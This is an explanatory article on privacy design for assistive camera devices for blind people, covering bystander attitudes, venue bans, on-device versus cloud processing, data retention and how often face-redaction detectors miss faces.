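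The blind participants liked the distance, head direction and position outputs most and cared least about age. One explained that people talking on their phones are confusing, because a blind person cannot tell whom they are addressing. About 30% of sighted participants did not want the device to report head direction. More objected to it reporting facial expression (36% in the live trial and 48% online).

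A task can require less information about bystanders than it seems to. For example, a blind person can say "excuse me" to ask a passer-by for directions without knowing the passer-by's gender. Some blind participants listened for gender so that they could choose between "sir" and "ma'am", and one said "excuse me, sir" to a woman. The prototype's F-score for gender, which combines false and missed identifications, was 0.78, where a perfect system would get 1.

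How visible the camera was also mattered. In the online survey, 78 of the 90 people who watched the head-mounted camera agreed it was easy to notice, compared with 14 of the 90 who watched the glasses. The glasses group felt more uncomfortable about being on camera. But one blind participant refused to wear bulkier glasses because they would draw unwanted attention, and a phone worn on the chest may draw the same attention.

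### Whether an assistive purpose changes people's minds

According to Lee and colleagues' summary, *The AT Effect* (Profita, Albaghli and colleagues, 2016) found that people are more accepting of a camera when they know it helps a disabled person. Participants watched videos filmed from a bystander's viewpoint, and Profita and colleagues acknowledged that people might react differently in person. The live trial gives the finding some support, since sighted participants approved of blind people using the glasses in public (2.4) far more than of anyone using them (0.6).

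In *Up to a Limit?*, Ahmed, Kapadia and colleagues (2018) tested how far this goodwill extends. Two researchers, one visually impaired, wore a Microsoft HoloLens, a bulky augmented-reality headset, around two technology workplaces. A colleague gave a survey to people who noticed the headset and looked curious. The survey card said the wearer had probably seen their name, age, height, weight and birthday. In fact the headset collected none of this, as the researchers explained when people returned the survey.

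Sixty-one survey respondents rated how upset they would be, from 1 (indifferent) to 5 (very upset), if the headset shared publicly available information about them. The average was 2.12 for a visually impaired wearer and 2.50 for a sighted one. The ratings were 1.55 and 2.56 for exact age, but 3.27 and 3.73 for a home address. Only 9 to 16 people rated each type of information, so the individual figures are rough. Still, it is believable that people are somewhat more tolerant when the wearer is visually impaired, but tend to object to sharing their home address with either wearer.

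Participants were more relaxed about a device revealing what a sighted person could already see. They rated a blind colleague learning their approximate height and weight at just 1.12, although the visually impaired participants in Akter and colleagues' study often considered it improper to ask about weight. The rating rose to 1.81 for a device that revealed they were nearby but out of sight. Most of the nine people interviewed thought the device's view should match natural vision. One imagined a boss who could always detect what junior staff were doing behind him.

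Interviewees also distinguished between information that exists and information that is easy to get. One knew that friends' birthday messages had made his birth date public, but he wanted anyone looking for it to have to scroll through years of posts. Others would share more after a conversation, and accepted that a device could remind a colleague of something they had already told that colleague. Both views count against an app that looks up passers-by automatically, even if it uses only public information.

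### What survey answers can predict

Most of these answers concern imaginary or staged encounters, and people often don't act as they say they would. Ahmed and colleagues found a mismatch even between interview and survey answers. Nearly all the interviewees said they would not give blind people extra privileges, but only about half the survey participants had given blind and sighted recipients identical scores. Politeness may also distort the results, since it is hard to tell a researcher that a blind person's aid makes you uncomfortable.

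Online surveys can also attract automated responses. During early recruitment for their bystander survey, Akter and colleagues judged that 211 of 318 responses came from bots. They tightened the entry requirements and added checks before collecting the answers they analysed, but a company that commissions a quick online poll might not take these precautions.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses and 293 bystanders in China, using six scenes that included a street, a hospital and a gym. On a seven-point scale, bystanders' concern averaged 5.07 and wearers' own concern 4.59. Bystanders wanted more control over sharing, and more consent beforehand, than wearers were willing to offer. In the gym, the gap over control of sharing was one point. Wearers who were more familiar with the glasses worried less, while bystanders'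 concern stayed high.

Depending on the scene, 65–90% of bystanders said they would take defensive action. Between 52% and 80% said they would avoid the camera, and between 26% and 51% said they would ask the wearer to stop. It is hard to believe that so many would actually ask. If a quarter of passers-by did, a wearer who passed 200 people on an hour's walk would be asked to stop about 50 times. Most passers-by would probably keep walking, and many would never notice the glasses.

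The wearers in these scenes were making travel videos and recording workouts, rather than using the camera for help with tasks such as finding a door. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated preferences, not behaviour, and call for research on people with disabilities. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of how strangers would treat a blind person with a cane and a chest-worn phone.

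Surveys are better at ranking which device outputs bystanders will accept than at predicting how bystanders will react in public. Researchers using different methods and participants found that bystanders readily accept a device reporting their distance but resist it revealing their name to a stranger. Designers can rely on that ranking. To find out how many people will step aside, complain or call security, a team has to run a trial in a real street or shop and have an observer count them.

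### How much latitude assistive use deserves

The case for giving blind users special latitude is that these devices bring them closer to equality with sighted people. One of Akter and colleagues' participants said of sighted people, "They can see me and they can feel free to make any judgments". Sighted people can tell roughly how far away a stranger is, which way the stranger is facing and whether the stranger looks annoyed, and nobody expects them to get consent first. An assistive device can tell a blind person the same things.

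Some people would go further and give blind users information that makes up for a disadvantage, even if sighted people don't receive it in the same form. One of Ahmed and colleagues' interviewees was happy for a device to tell a blind colleague whether she was at her desk, because a sighted person can check at a glance while a blind person may have to walk over. A warning that somebody is following close behind has a similar justification and matters more.

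Critics reply that a camera system, unlike the human eye, can keep an exact copy of a scene, search it months later, compare a face with millions of others and send the results to a company. People can also notice when someone is looking. Most of Ahmed and colleagues' interviewees did not want to share information with someone out of view, partly because another person's gaze signals that they may be taking something in. Blind bystanders miss that signal and cannot see the camera either. *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (Zhao, Yao and colleagues, 2022) investigates this problem.

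Another objection is that a company can sell cameras to millions of sighted customers while its advertising features the much smaller number of people who depend on them. CNIL notes that promoters emphasise the glasses' usefulness to disabled people, and insists that their spread must not undermine everyone's rights. In its January 2026 survey of 2,128 French adults, 67% saw the glasses as a risk to privacy. One of Ahmed and colleagues' interviewees worried that a sighted person might pick up a blind colleague's device and use it.

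The equality argument is convincing for live description, but it does not justify storing video of strangers or searching the web for their faces, because no sighted pedestrian can do either by looking. It also does not entitle a company's sighted customers to the same functions. But the commercial objection is a poor reason to refuse a blind person a description of the street. Large sales to sighted people probably also help explain why blind people can now buy camera glasses for much less than OrCam's reading camera cost.

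Britain's Liberal Democrats published a plan on November 30 to restrict sales of camera glasses to blind and partially sighted people (Faisal, 2026, *UK Urged to Limit Camera Smart Glasses to Blind Buyers Only*). Buyers would need a Certificate of Vision Impairment or an assessment from a National Health Service low-vision professional, and passing the glasses to anyone else would be an offence. The government says it is considering what action to take.

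The plan would prevent much of the covert filming, but it would also disadvantage disabled people. It would exclude those who can see but cannot read or cannot hold a phone. Prices might rise because the market would be so small. If only visually impaired people could legally own the glasses, wearing them would reveal a disability to every passer-by who knew the law.

### Suspicion and venue bans in 2026

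Bystanders have reason to be suspicious. According to SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026), a BBC investigation in January found dozens of male influencers using Meta's glasses to film women without their knowledge. One video, viewed 1.3 million times, included the woman's phone number, and strangers began calling and messaging her.

British venues responded in August with different rules. The courts of England and Wales banned the glasses and had staff confiscate them at the entrance. ATG Theatres said it would ask audience members to take theirs off. The pub chain Wetherspoons told its staff that customers could not record other people without consent, which restricted recording but not wearing the glasses. By November, *Some places have already banned AI glasses* (Parvez, 2026) listed courtrooms, schools and theatres among the places with bans.

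SmarterArticles found no public sign that any of the British venues had consulted a disability organisation before banning the glasses. In October, the Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB) and the charity Guide Dogs warned in BBC coverage that bans could exclude disabled people who rely on the glasses. They asked venues to allow the glasses as a "reasonable adjustment", a term from equality law.

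Aled Brassington, an optometrist near Manchester, wrote to the Guardian that most people who bought Meta's glasses from the practice had a visual impairment or a learning difficulty. After a week of headlines about "pervert glasses", these patients worried that strangers would assume the worst of them. Colin Hughes, who has muscular dystrophy and cannot pick up a smartphone, uses the glasses to make calls and send messages by voice. Hughes argued that safety measures should distinguish recording from the many functions that record nothing.

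One optometrist's customers are not enough evidence to establish how common the anxiety is, or how often anyone has challenged a blind wearer. But disabled people were already worried about other people's reactions before the headlines appeared. A visually impaired participant in Akter and colleagues' study said wearing such glasses would make them "feel like a robot". A user who expects to have to explain the device at every venue may leave it at home, even if none ever turns them away.

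Hughes's distinction is fair but difficult to enforce, because door staff cannot see whether a camera is storing anything. Automatic shut-off avoids disputes with them. Wang and colleagues asked ten researchers and designers and ten glasses users to rate twelve privacy protections. Disabling recording in sensitive places scored highest for effectiveness, at 6.8 out of 7 from the first group and 6.0 from the second. For a blind user, though, a total shut-off could remove guidance in the hospital or changing room where they need it most. Blocking only storage and transmission there, while the phone continues to analyse frames, would protect other people and let the user keep that guidance.

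### Choosing each output

A designer can ask three questions about each piece of information the device might give about another person. The first is whether the task needs it. If not, that output should be off, even if bystanders would tolerate it. The second is whether a sighted person in the same place would have it. If not, the designer needs a specific reason to provide it, such as the user's safety. The third is whether a less precise output would work equally well. If so, it should replace the precise one.

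For the hour's walk with a chest-worn phone, the answers might look like this:

| Output | Does the walk need it? | Would a sighted person have it? | Coarser output | Setting for the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Yes, to avoid collisions | Yes, roughly | "Near" instead of metres | On |
| Head direction | Only when the user wants to speak to someone | Yes, at close range | "Facing you" or "facing away" | On request |
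| Facial expression | No | Yes, though people misread it | A visible action, such as "on the phone" | Off |
| Name | No | Only for people they know | "Someone you know" | Off |

Distance needs the most careful tuning, because a wrong setting can cause a collision. Lee and colleagues' prototype had a simple mode that described anyone within 15 feet (about 4.6 metres) as "near". If the user walks at 0.72 metres a second and somebody approaches at 1.4, they will meet about two seconds after the warning begins. The spoken warning takes up part of that time and leaves the user little to react, so the designer might move the threshold further out rather than report exact distances, which would not give the user any more time.

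The prototype also estimated distance from the height of the person's face, so it had to find a face first. A depth sensor or the outline of a body can give the distance without examining anyone's features. *Accessing Passersby Proxemic Signals through a Head-Worn Camera* (2021), a follow-up analysis of data from 10 blind and 40 sighted people, treats presence, position, distance and head direction as separate signals. A designer can do the same and switch off the signals that the user does not need on a walk.

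Detecting head direction requires a sharper picture than the small grey frames from the running example, which can't reliably show where someone a few metres away is looking. Leaving the feature on for the whole walk would capture every passer-by in more detail to help with an occasional conversation. It would be better for the user to press a button when they want to ask for help. The phone could then take one sharper frame, indicate whether anyone nearby is facing the user, and delete the frame.

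Describing facial expressions is harder to defend. One of Lee and colleagues' blind participants wanted this feature so as not to ask an upset person for help, which is considerate and something sighted people do all the time. But the software can only guess feelings from faces, and several of Akter and colleagues' bystanders feared it would guess wrong. Telling the user that someone is on the phone or hurrying gives them a reason to ask somebody else without claiming to know anyone's mood. The answer could reasonably be different at a family dinner, where the user can ask relatives whether they mind.

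Being told who is nearby has strong social value for blind people. Lee and colleagues' blind participants agreed that face recognition helped them start conversations with people they knew, and more than 85% of the online sighted group would let a blind acquaintance's device recognise them. Sighted people also recognise friends in the street. The device could therefore match faces only against a short list of people who have agreed to be on it.

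Finding a friend in a crowd means analysing strangers' faces. Announcing "someone you know" instead of a name hides the friend's identity from anyone who overhears the phone, but the software still has to compare every face with the user's list of known faces. If the user passed 200 people and each appeared in eight frames, continuous recognition could analyse up to 1,600 images of faces. A button that checks only the person standing in front of the user, and discards the result if there is no match, would avoid nearly all of this analysis.

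## Choosing what stays on the phone and what is sent away

After deciding what the device will tell its user, a designer must decide where the analysis happens. The model can run on the phone or on a company's server, or a person can watch over a video call. This choice affects who sees a picture of the street and what records of it remain.

### One frame, three routes

Suppose one of the 7,200 frames from the hour's walk shows a man leaving a pharmacy with a paper bag.

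AI Guide Dog would keep that frame on the phone. The software shrinks it and passes it to a model that also uses the previous ten frames, because the last five seconds help to show how fast the user is walking. The phone must therefore keep the picture of the man, or numbers calculated from it, for about five seconds. Nobody sees it unless the app saves it for another purpose, such as a crash report. Jadhav and colleagues write that the app doesn't store or share raw camera or sensor data but does send "anonymized model performance metrics" to a server, and they don't list those metrics. An outsider could learn almost nothing from a weekly count of dropped frames, but could use a timed entry for every walk to work out when a blind person was away from home.

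With cloud processing, the phone compresses the frame and sends it to the app maker's server, which may forward it to a separate AI provider. Copies can sit in the phone's upload queue, on both companies' servers, and in any data either company keeps for fixing faults or training models. Employees with access and any contractors who review footage can look at them. Both companies probably log the time and some kind of account number. The AI's answer needs as much care as the picture, because a description such as "An elderly man is leaving a pharmacy with a paper bag" contains most of what was private in the frame. A company that deletes images promptly may still keep that text.

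On a video call, the helper sees moving images and usually hears the street. *SENSEYE* (Bappy, Seppänen and Hoque, 2026) describes a chest-mounted prototype whose video link ran at 15 to 30 frames a second. At that rate, a ten-minute call shows the helper more frames than the phone in the running example analyses in an hour. The helper might also know the man. The service may record the call, and it will probably log who called, who answered and how long the call lasted. That log can protect the user. One of the 18 blind people interviewed for *Privacy Concerns for Visual Assistance Technologies* (Stangl, Shiroma and colleagues, 2022) liked that agents at Aira, which employs trained helpers, give a name when they answer, so that there is somebody to report if something goes wrong.

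| Design | Who can see the frame | What may remain | Frames that leave the phone in the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the phone | Nobody, unless the app saves it or someone gets into the phone | Spoken messages, performance figures, crash reports | 0 |
| Cloud model, every frame | Staff at the app maker and the AI provider | Images, answers, account and time | 7,200 |
| Cloud model, ten requests | The same people | The same records, for ten moments | 10 |
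| One ten-minute video call | The helper, and the service if it records | A recording, a log naming both people | 9,000–18,000 |

Of the apps in the two cloud rows, the one that uploads a single picture when its user asks a question exposes about 1/700 as many frames as the one that streams the whole walk.

### Delay and battery

SENSEYE runs its models on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer board built for AI, which the user carries with a battery, a depth camera and a mobile modem. The object detector took 4.5 milliseconds to process a picture on that board. Bappy and colleagues say the whole delay, from picture to speech, is often under 100 milliseconds. They also say that sending images to the cloud can add one or two seconds, but they don't report measuring this.

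If they are right, the delay is serious for a walking user. Lee and colleagues' prototype labels a person "near" at 15 feet. Someone walking towards the user from that distance would reach the user in about two seconds, so the warning could arrive just before the collision. A two-second delay hardly matters to someone sitting at a table with a letter.

Faster models bring little benefit once the analysis is on the phone. A phone that processes two frames a second may take half a second to capture a new obstacle, and a spoken warning takes about another second. Replacing the spoken warning with a short beep would save a noticeable amount of time, while making the detector a few milliseconds faster would not.

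Battery figures are harder to compare. SENSEYE drew about 10 watts on average, and Bappy and colleagues expect a 2,200 milliamp-hour battery to run it for three to four hours. Three hours at 10 watts takes 30 watt-hours, so the battery would have to supply nearly 14 volts, several times the voltage of a single phone cell. An iPhone 13's battery holds about 12 watt-hours and would last roughly 75 minutes under the same load. Bappy and colleagues acknowledge that phones do this kind of work more efficiently, but an app that drains the battery during an outing can leave its user without guidance for the trip home.

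Jadhav and colleagues reduced the load on an iPhone 13 by storing the model's internal numbers in 16 bits and analysing two frames a second, a rate they judged sufficient for a slow walker. They reported the app's graphics processor use at different settings, but not battery life or delay.

Uploading also uses power because the phone's radio has to work throughout. SENSEYE's video link carried about 4.1 megabits a second, or 1.9 gigabytes an hour. None of these teams compared local and cloud processing on the same phone. A reviewer can do so in an afternoon by walking the same route twice, once with each method, starting from a full charge each time and preferably using an older phone like those many users own.

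### Accuracy

Engineers often fit a model onto a small device by quantisation, storing its numbers with fewer bits. Bappy and colleagues tried this with several detectors on what appears to be a single photograph of a bicycle, a dog and a car. With 32-bit numbers, a small detector called YOLOv8n found all three in 11 milliseconds. With 16 bits, it found them in 6.6 milliseconds with the same confidence. With 8 bits, it took 4.7 milliseconds but missed the car, and its confidence in the dog fell from 93% to 27%. The detector the team chose for SENSEYE still found all three objects at 8 bits. One photograph is weak evidence, but developers who compress a model should check that it still detects cars.

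Keeping the work on the phone also limited AI Guide Dog. On recorded test walks, its best model recognised 56% of the moments labelled as left turns and 58% of those labelled as right turns. When it predicted a turn, it was correct about three times in four. These scores are low for an app meant to tell people where to turn, so users still need a cane and their own judgement. Jadhav and colleagues had also tried a heavier model but rejected it as too slow for a phone. It did only slightly better than the others when none of them had directions to work from, so it is unclear whether a server would have done much better.

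Describing a whole scene takes more computation than spotting a turn. SENSEYE uses a vision-language model, which produces text about a picture. The model has three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and described the test photograph as a black and white dog on a porch next to a red bike. At its measured speed, it took about 0.8 seconds to generate that sentence. A version with eight billion parameters did worse on this photograph, running at half the speed and producing questions about the difference between a bicycle and a regular bicycle instead of a description.

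Bappy and colleagues did not give the same picture to a cloud model. InSight's walking trial comes closer to a fair comparison, but its more successful server version used stronger models and responded more slowly. Vision-language models also change so quickly that a result from early 2026 may no longer hold. A buyer can compare the phone model and the cloud model on a particular task by collecting 50 photographs taken by blind people, including blurred and badly framed ones, asking both models the same questions about them, and having a sighted person check the answers.

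The buyer should count dangerous mistakes separately from trivial ones. A model that makes no dangerous mistakes in 50 tries could still have a true error rate of about 6%, which might be acceptable for choosing a shirt but not for reading a medicine label.

### Why "processed locally" needs checking

An app that analyses all its images on the phone can still send a lot of personal information to other companies. When an AI Guide Dog user asks for directions, Google receives the start and destination and returns a list of steps, each with a start point, an end point and an instruction such as "turn left". The phone then compares its own GPS position with the list, so the second-by-second record of the user's movements can stay on the phone. But a user who strays from the route and asks for new directions sends Google another position.

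Jadhav and colleagues' results give some idea of what the user gains when the app contacts Google. They score each model on a scale up to 1 that reflects both missed turns and false ones. Outdoors, adding GPS and Google's directions to one of their models raised its score from 0.61 to 0.65 for left turns and from 0.63 to 0.67 for right turns. Indoors it made almost no difference. The directions also get the user to the right place. A developer can reduce the disclosure by storing a map on the phone and working out the route there, or by starting the request from the nearest street corner. The app also works without a destination, and then it doesn't need to contact Google.

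Bappy and colleagues write that SENSEYE keeps raw video off servers for its AI functions and no longer relies on the cloud. Yet it speaks through gTTS, a software library that sends text to Google and gets sound back. If the team used it in the normal way, Google receives every sentence the device says, such as "Person detected at 1.5 meters", and so gets descriptions of what the camera sees even though the images stay with the user. The device would also fall silent wherever it lost its connection, which is a safety problem.

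Its location feature involves more outside parties. The device publishes its position about every ten seconds so that trusted contacts can follow the user on a map. It finds the place name through an address-lookup service, and when GPS fails, it uses another online service to estimate its position from its internet address. The user may want to share a live position with a relative, but only one part of this system is "on-device."

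The word "edge" causes similar confusion. Edge A-Eye, an indoor navigation project in Montreal, also uses a phone worn on the chest. In *Indoor Navigation for People With Visual Impairment in Canada*, Kaboré, Annan and colleagues (2026) use "edge" to mean processing either on the device or on a local server. Their design divides the work between the phone, nearby servers and the cloud. The phone sends tasks it lacks the power to do to a nearby server, and one of these servers would receive raw sound from the phone and turn it into text. A hospital with such a system could truthfully advertise edge processing while collecting recordings of its waiting room.

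A reviewer can test these claims without reading any code by taking the phone for a walk in flight mode. Any feature that stops working depends on the network. The reviewer can then reconnect the phone and record which addresses the app contacts and how much data it sends, because an app can work offline and upload everything afterwards. An upload of several hundred kilobytes is suspiciously large if it is supposed to contain only a few performance figures.

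### What blind users say they want

Stangl and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 40,000 photographs taken by blind people, over 10% of which showed personal information such as medical or financial details or other people's faces. They also summarise a 2020 survey in which Akter and colleagues asked 155 blind and low-vision people about sharing images they could not see. Respondents' concern depended on who received the picture and whether it showed them or something else. A single "share images" switch does not let users choose by recipient or by what the picture shows.

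The 18 people Stangl and colleagues interviewed, ten of whom mainly used Aira, disagreed about whether a person or a machine was safer. Some trusted Aira's agents because they are trained and could lose their jobs, while others preferred an AI model because nobody would write down their card number or judge them. Users of both kinds of service often did not know what happened to their images. One wondered whether the AI app's photographs were stored in the cloud or "just kept on my phone".

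Stangl and colleagues also asked the participants to rate 21 kinds of private content. The participants considered sharing each kind knowingly and unknowingly, with a human service and with an AI service. Sharing something unknowingly is the greater risk with continuous capture.

Privacy policies would not have cleared up the participants' uncertainty. Of the 13 companies whose policies Stangl and colleagues analysed, seven did not disclose that they collected users' images and videos. None explained how long it kept them, or how users could delete them or opt out of recording. Only two disclosed whether they sold such data to third parties, and both sold it. One participant believed that Aira let users opt out of having their information retained, but admitted forgetting about this option during calls. The analysis dates from 2022 and companies may have rewritten their policies since, so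 buyers would need to check the current versions for the same information.

Newer AI tools let users keep private information from people they might otherwise ask for help. Sharma, Ide and colleagues (2025), in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT*, interviewed 21 blind and low-vision people in the United States. Some used AI to read pregnancy tests and mammograms without involving anyone they knew. Others checked their photographs before posting them, in case an apartment number or a bra was visible in the background. If the model runs in the cloud, they have to upload a photograph to find out whether it is safe to share.

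Some people are more afraid of a company seeing their photographs than of other people seeing them. One participant in Sharma and colleagues' study would not let AI process photographs taken at an expensive restaurant, for fear of losing disability benefits. Participants wanted processing on the phone and a guarantee that companies would keep none of their data.

In *Innovation for Access*, Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) report American Foundation for the Blind figures from 622 people who used AI to describe images, 290 of them blind or with low vision. Of all these users, 60% would prefer an AI reader to a human one if it neither saved nor shared images. If it shared them with a technology company, 17% of the disabled users and 28% of the others would still prefer it. The 60% and 17% are easy to misread because they describe different groups. The foundation's *Privacy Concerns* divides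 the answers by sight instead. When images would be shared, the preference for AI fell from 60% to 16% among blind and low-vision users, and from 55% to 21% among sighted users.

The question combined saving with sharing, so the answers don't show which of the two people minded. A cloud service that deleted each image immediately might satisfy many of those who objected. The alternative was a human reader, so the 84% of blind and low-vision users who turned down the sharing AI were choosing help from a person over help from that AI, not going without help. The question was also about their own documents, so the answers are little evidence of how they would feel about uploading images of strangers on a street, and no evidence of how the strangers would feel.

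In the Edge A-Eye workshop, visually impaired participants, researchers and industry partners drew up privacy requirements together. They wanted the system to process only the data needed for navigation, let users refuse any other data collection, blur faces automatically, strictly limit how long data is kept and let users control storage. The project's published design also includes "digital-twin" models of how visually impaired people behave, which fits poorly with these requirements because the models need behavioural data from someone. Kaboré and colleagues don't explain how users could refuse to supply it.

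### Setting the defaults

On-device processing should be the default for anything that runs throughout the walk. It avoids the network delay, works without a signal, and is the only arrangement that protects bystanders without requiring them to do anything. The developer should first remove whatever isn't needed for the walk, and users may well welcome this. Edge A-Eye dropped the gyroscope from route guidance because it made hands-free use difficult and drained the battery. It also stopped reading signs automatically and now reads them only when the user presses a button or asks. Convenience was the reason for both changes, but the second also means that the app analyzes whatever is in view less often.

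The user should make a separate decision each time something is sent away from the phone, but the request itself can be that decision. The user presses a button and asks what a sign says, and the phone sends one frame. Nobody could answer a warning box for every picture if a walk produced 7,200 of them, and a user crossing a road should not have to answer any. When Taheri and colleagues asked eight disabled people about privacy controls on individual messages to AI assistants, four didn't want them. A live video call needs one decision at the start, a sound that marks when images start and stop leaving the phone, and a time limit. If the phone's own model fails, the app should tell the user and ask before switching to the cloud.

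Every kind of data needs a specific retention period, because the amount a company holds grows with how long it keeps it. At two frames a second, five seconds of video is ten frames. If the user takes one hour-long walk a day and passes 200 people each time, 30 days of video is 216,000 frames, recording 6,000 encounters. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants thought that AI companies should keep data for no more than a year. That may be reasonable for a typed preference, but here it would mean keeping 2.6 million frames.

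In the running example, the phone could overwrite each frame after about five seconds and delete the route when the walk ends. The server could delete an uploaded image as soon as it has returned the answer. It could also keep no copy of the answer, which the user can save on the phone. Error reports could contain no images and be deleted after two weeks. These periods are suggestions rather than research findings, and a developer who needs to keep data longer should be able to explain why.

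Developers need footage of a missed kerb or bollard to fix the error, and a user who has been knocked over may want evidence. A button that saves the last five seconds on the phone, and lets the user decide later whether to send them to anyone, is a better way to meet these needs than keeping everything in case of an accident. SENSEYE has a 512-gigabyte drive, enough for about 270 hours of video at the rate of its video link, and Bappy and colleagues suggest that a future version could log places visited and obstacles met for mobility trainers. They would ask for permission, but the log would still need an end date, even if its purpose were legitimate.

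These choices only help users who can find the controls. One participant in Taheri and colleagues' study complained that a control they wanted was behind three buttons. Every privacy setting on an assistive device should work with the phone's screen reader. The most urgent one, stopping all uploads, should also work by voice or a physical button while the phone is strapped to the user's chest. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend letting people switch easily between cloud and on-device processing, or choose on-device processing permanently. A permanent choice suits the Aira user who forgot about opting out, because they wouldn't have to remember to do it during a call.

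### When the cloud or a helper is the better choice

Keeping everything on the phone can also harm the user if the phone's model makes more dangerous mistakes than the cloud model. Among the blind and low-vision people in the foundation's survey, 21% said a mistake in an AI description had hurt them. One asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of ointment and heard "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The survey doesn't show whether the tools at fault ran on phones or servers. But if a developer's own tests show that the cloud model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, a user reading a medicine label may sensibly prefer it, though they should still check the dose with a person.

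The newest phones run the best local models, so a rule against cloud processing would leave people who can only afford older phones with worse descriptions or none. For these users, a developer can run walking guidance on the phone, where delay is dangerous, and send questions they ask while standing still to the cloud.

Some tasks require human help. Kaboré and colleagues watched 13 visually impaired people make a simulated visit to an eye clinic with their usual canes and devices. Only four found the examination room, 54 metres away, and 85% preferred help from a person in the optical shop. A remote helper can't replace on-site staff but can handle long, unpredictable tasks. A participant in Stangl and colleagues' study spent 90 minutes with an Aira agent finding and completing a job application.

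A user can agree to share their own information, but not that of other people in the picture. A close-up of an ointment tube at the kitchen table usually shows nobody else, so the user alone can decide whether to send it away for a better answer. A frame of a busy pavement may show a dozen people who haven't agreed to this. If the user needs the cloud to read a bus number there, the phone can crop the picture to the front of the bus before sending it.

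## Removing identifying detail from images and location logs

Even a phone that overwrites nearly all its frames will sometimes keep or send one, for example when the user asks a cloud model about a sign or reports a missed kerb. Redacting such an image means blurring, masking or replacing the parts that identify someone or show private content. Redaction protects people less than deleting the image, because it only works if the software finds everything that needs covering.

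### From detection to deletion

A face detector draws a box around each region of a frame that looks like a face and gives it a confidence score from 0 to 1. The software covers every box that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold covers more faces, but also more regions that aren't faces.

Next, a tracker links the boxes that belong to the same person from one frame to the next. If the detector finds a woman's face in frames 10 and 12 but misses it in frame 11, the tracker can estimate where it was and cover it. It can also work backwards from the first detection, as long as the phone still holds the earlier frames. Linking boxes is harder at low frame rates. At two frames a second, someone who crosses the view at 1.4 metres a second moves 70 centimetres between frames, nearly five times the width of a face. The boxes don't overlap, so the tracker has to rely on clothing or a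 predicted path.

The software then changes the pixels inside each box and deletes the original image. Developers can easily miss an unredacted copy, which may survive as a thumbnail, in the upload queue or in a crash report. If a company keeps the originals in case it needs them, a break-in or a court order can still expose the unredacted images.

The navigation model should process each frame in working memory before redaction. The phone then redacts only the copy it will save or send, so a misplaced mask can't hide a bollard from the obstacle detector.

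### How many faces detectors miss

Meta built EgoBlur to blur faces and number plates in recordings from its Aria research glasses. In *EgoBlur*, Raina, Somasundaram and colleagues (2023) tested it on posed videos and on first-person video from the glasses. It found 99.8% of the faces in the posed videos, but in the first-person video it found 93.8% in colour and 89.9% in greyscale. A supplier who quotes only the 99.8% figure is reporting performance in conditions that a walking user will rarely meet.

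MediaPipe, a detector designed to run quickly, did much worse on the first-person video, finding 53.3% of faces in colour and 39.0% in greyscale. This is a problem for anyone who wants to redact on a phone, because MediaPipe is small enough to run easily on one, while EgoBlur's current face and number plate models are about 400 megabytes each, according to Meta's *EgoBlur* page.

Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026), in *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, compared EgoBlur with newer tools on street footage from a car and from a small vehicle in a bicycle lane. They marked 349 faces in 300 frames and counted a face as protected if the blur covered at least 80% of its bounding box.

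| Tool | Faces protected | Regions blurred by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| EgoBlur, default threshold (0.9) | 42.7% | 3 |
| EgoBlur, lower threshold (0.5) | 59.9% | 148 |
| UrbanAnonymizer | 93.7% | 486 |
| deface | 96.6% | 414 |
| Buettner and colleagues' system | 97.1% | 149 |

EgoBlur's score is less than half what Meta measured. The coverage rule explains little of the difference, since EgoBlur located only 44.1% of the faces in the first place. More likely causes are the footage, which includes small faces and people behind car windows, and the cautious default threshold. Buettner and colleagues also tuned their own system on these recordings, which favours it, though it protected 97.8% of faces in a held-out public dataset. A phone on a pavement probably records larger faces than a car does, and in worse light than the posed videos, so neither team's figure for EgoBlur reliably predicts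 how it would perform there.

The new system's advantage comes partly from searching in more than one way. One model detects anything that matches the word "face", and another estimates each person's body position and infers where the head is. The system missed 10 faces with both models, 27 without the body model, and 86 without the face search.

This takes about three seconds a frame on a powerful desktop graphics card. Redacting all 7,200 frames from the hour's walk would take six hours, while the ten frames in a five-second clip would take half a minute. A phone would be far slower, and sending the clip to a server for redaction means the faces leave the phone unredacted, so the user's consent has to cover sending them in that form.

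### What a 1% miss rate means for one person

Suppose a detector finds a face in 99% of frames, and each miss is independent of the others. A person in view for 30 frames then has a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of appearing unmasked in at least one of them. Thirty frames is one second of ordinary video, or 15 seconds at two frames a second, which is about how long somebody might stand in front of the user at a crossing.

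The table applies the same formula to EgoBlur's measured rates. The device in the running example captures roughly eight frames of a pedestrian walking towards the user.

| Faces found per frame | Exposed at least once in 8 frames | Exposed at least once in 30 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 99.8% (posed video) | 2% | 6% |
| 99% (the example above) | 8% | 26% |
| 93.8% (first-person, colour) | 40% | 85% |
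| 89.9% (first-person, greyscale) | 57% | 96% |

A face detector's misses tend to cluster because successive frames are nearly alike. If it fails on a face turned away in deep shadow, it will probably fail on it again half a second later. Suppose that the user passes 200 people, each in view for 30 frames, and that the detector misses 1% of faces, leaving 60 unmasked pictures. If the misses are independent, about 52 people are exposed, nearly all of them in one or two frames. In the most extreme clustering, two people are exposed in all 30 of their frames and the other 198 are masked in every frame.

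Clustering therefore exposes fewer people, but it exposes each of them much more, because anyone trying to identify them can choose the clearest of 30 pictures. A tracker would not help, because it can only fill gaps between detections, and these two people were never detected.

In Raina and colleagues' tests on colour first-person video, EgoBlur found only 43.0% of faces that were cut off, compared with 85.4% of those in poor light, 89.2% of those partly hidden and 92.8% of those not facing the camera. In greyscale video, it found only 75.8% of faces in poor light. A camera at chest height will often cut off the heads of taller people standing close to the user, and these people take up most of the picture.

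Detectors can also miss more faces with dark skin, because underexposed dark skin has less contrast and because a detector may have been trained on few dark-skinned faces. On the posed videos, EgoBlur missed no more than 0.3% of faces at any step of the ten-step Monk skin tone scale. MediaPipe missed 0.9% at the fifth step and 3.4% at the darkest. Raina and colleagues report no breakdown by skin tone for the first-person video, where dark skin and bad light would occur together.

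An average over frames hides all of this. A reviewer would learn more by filming volunteers with different skin tones and heights, at both dusk and noon, and counting how many appear clearly in at least one redacted frame.

### Matching a face after redaction

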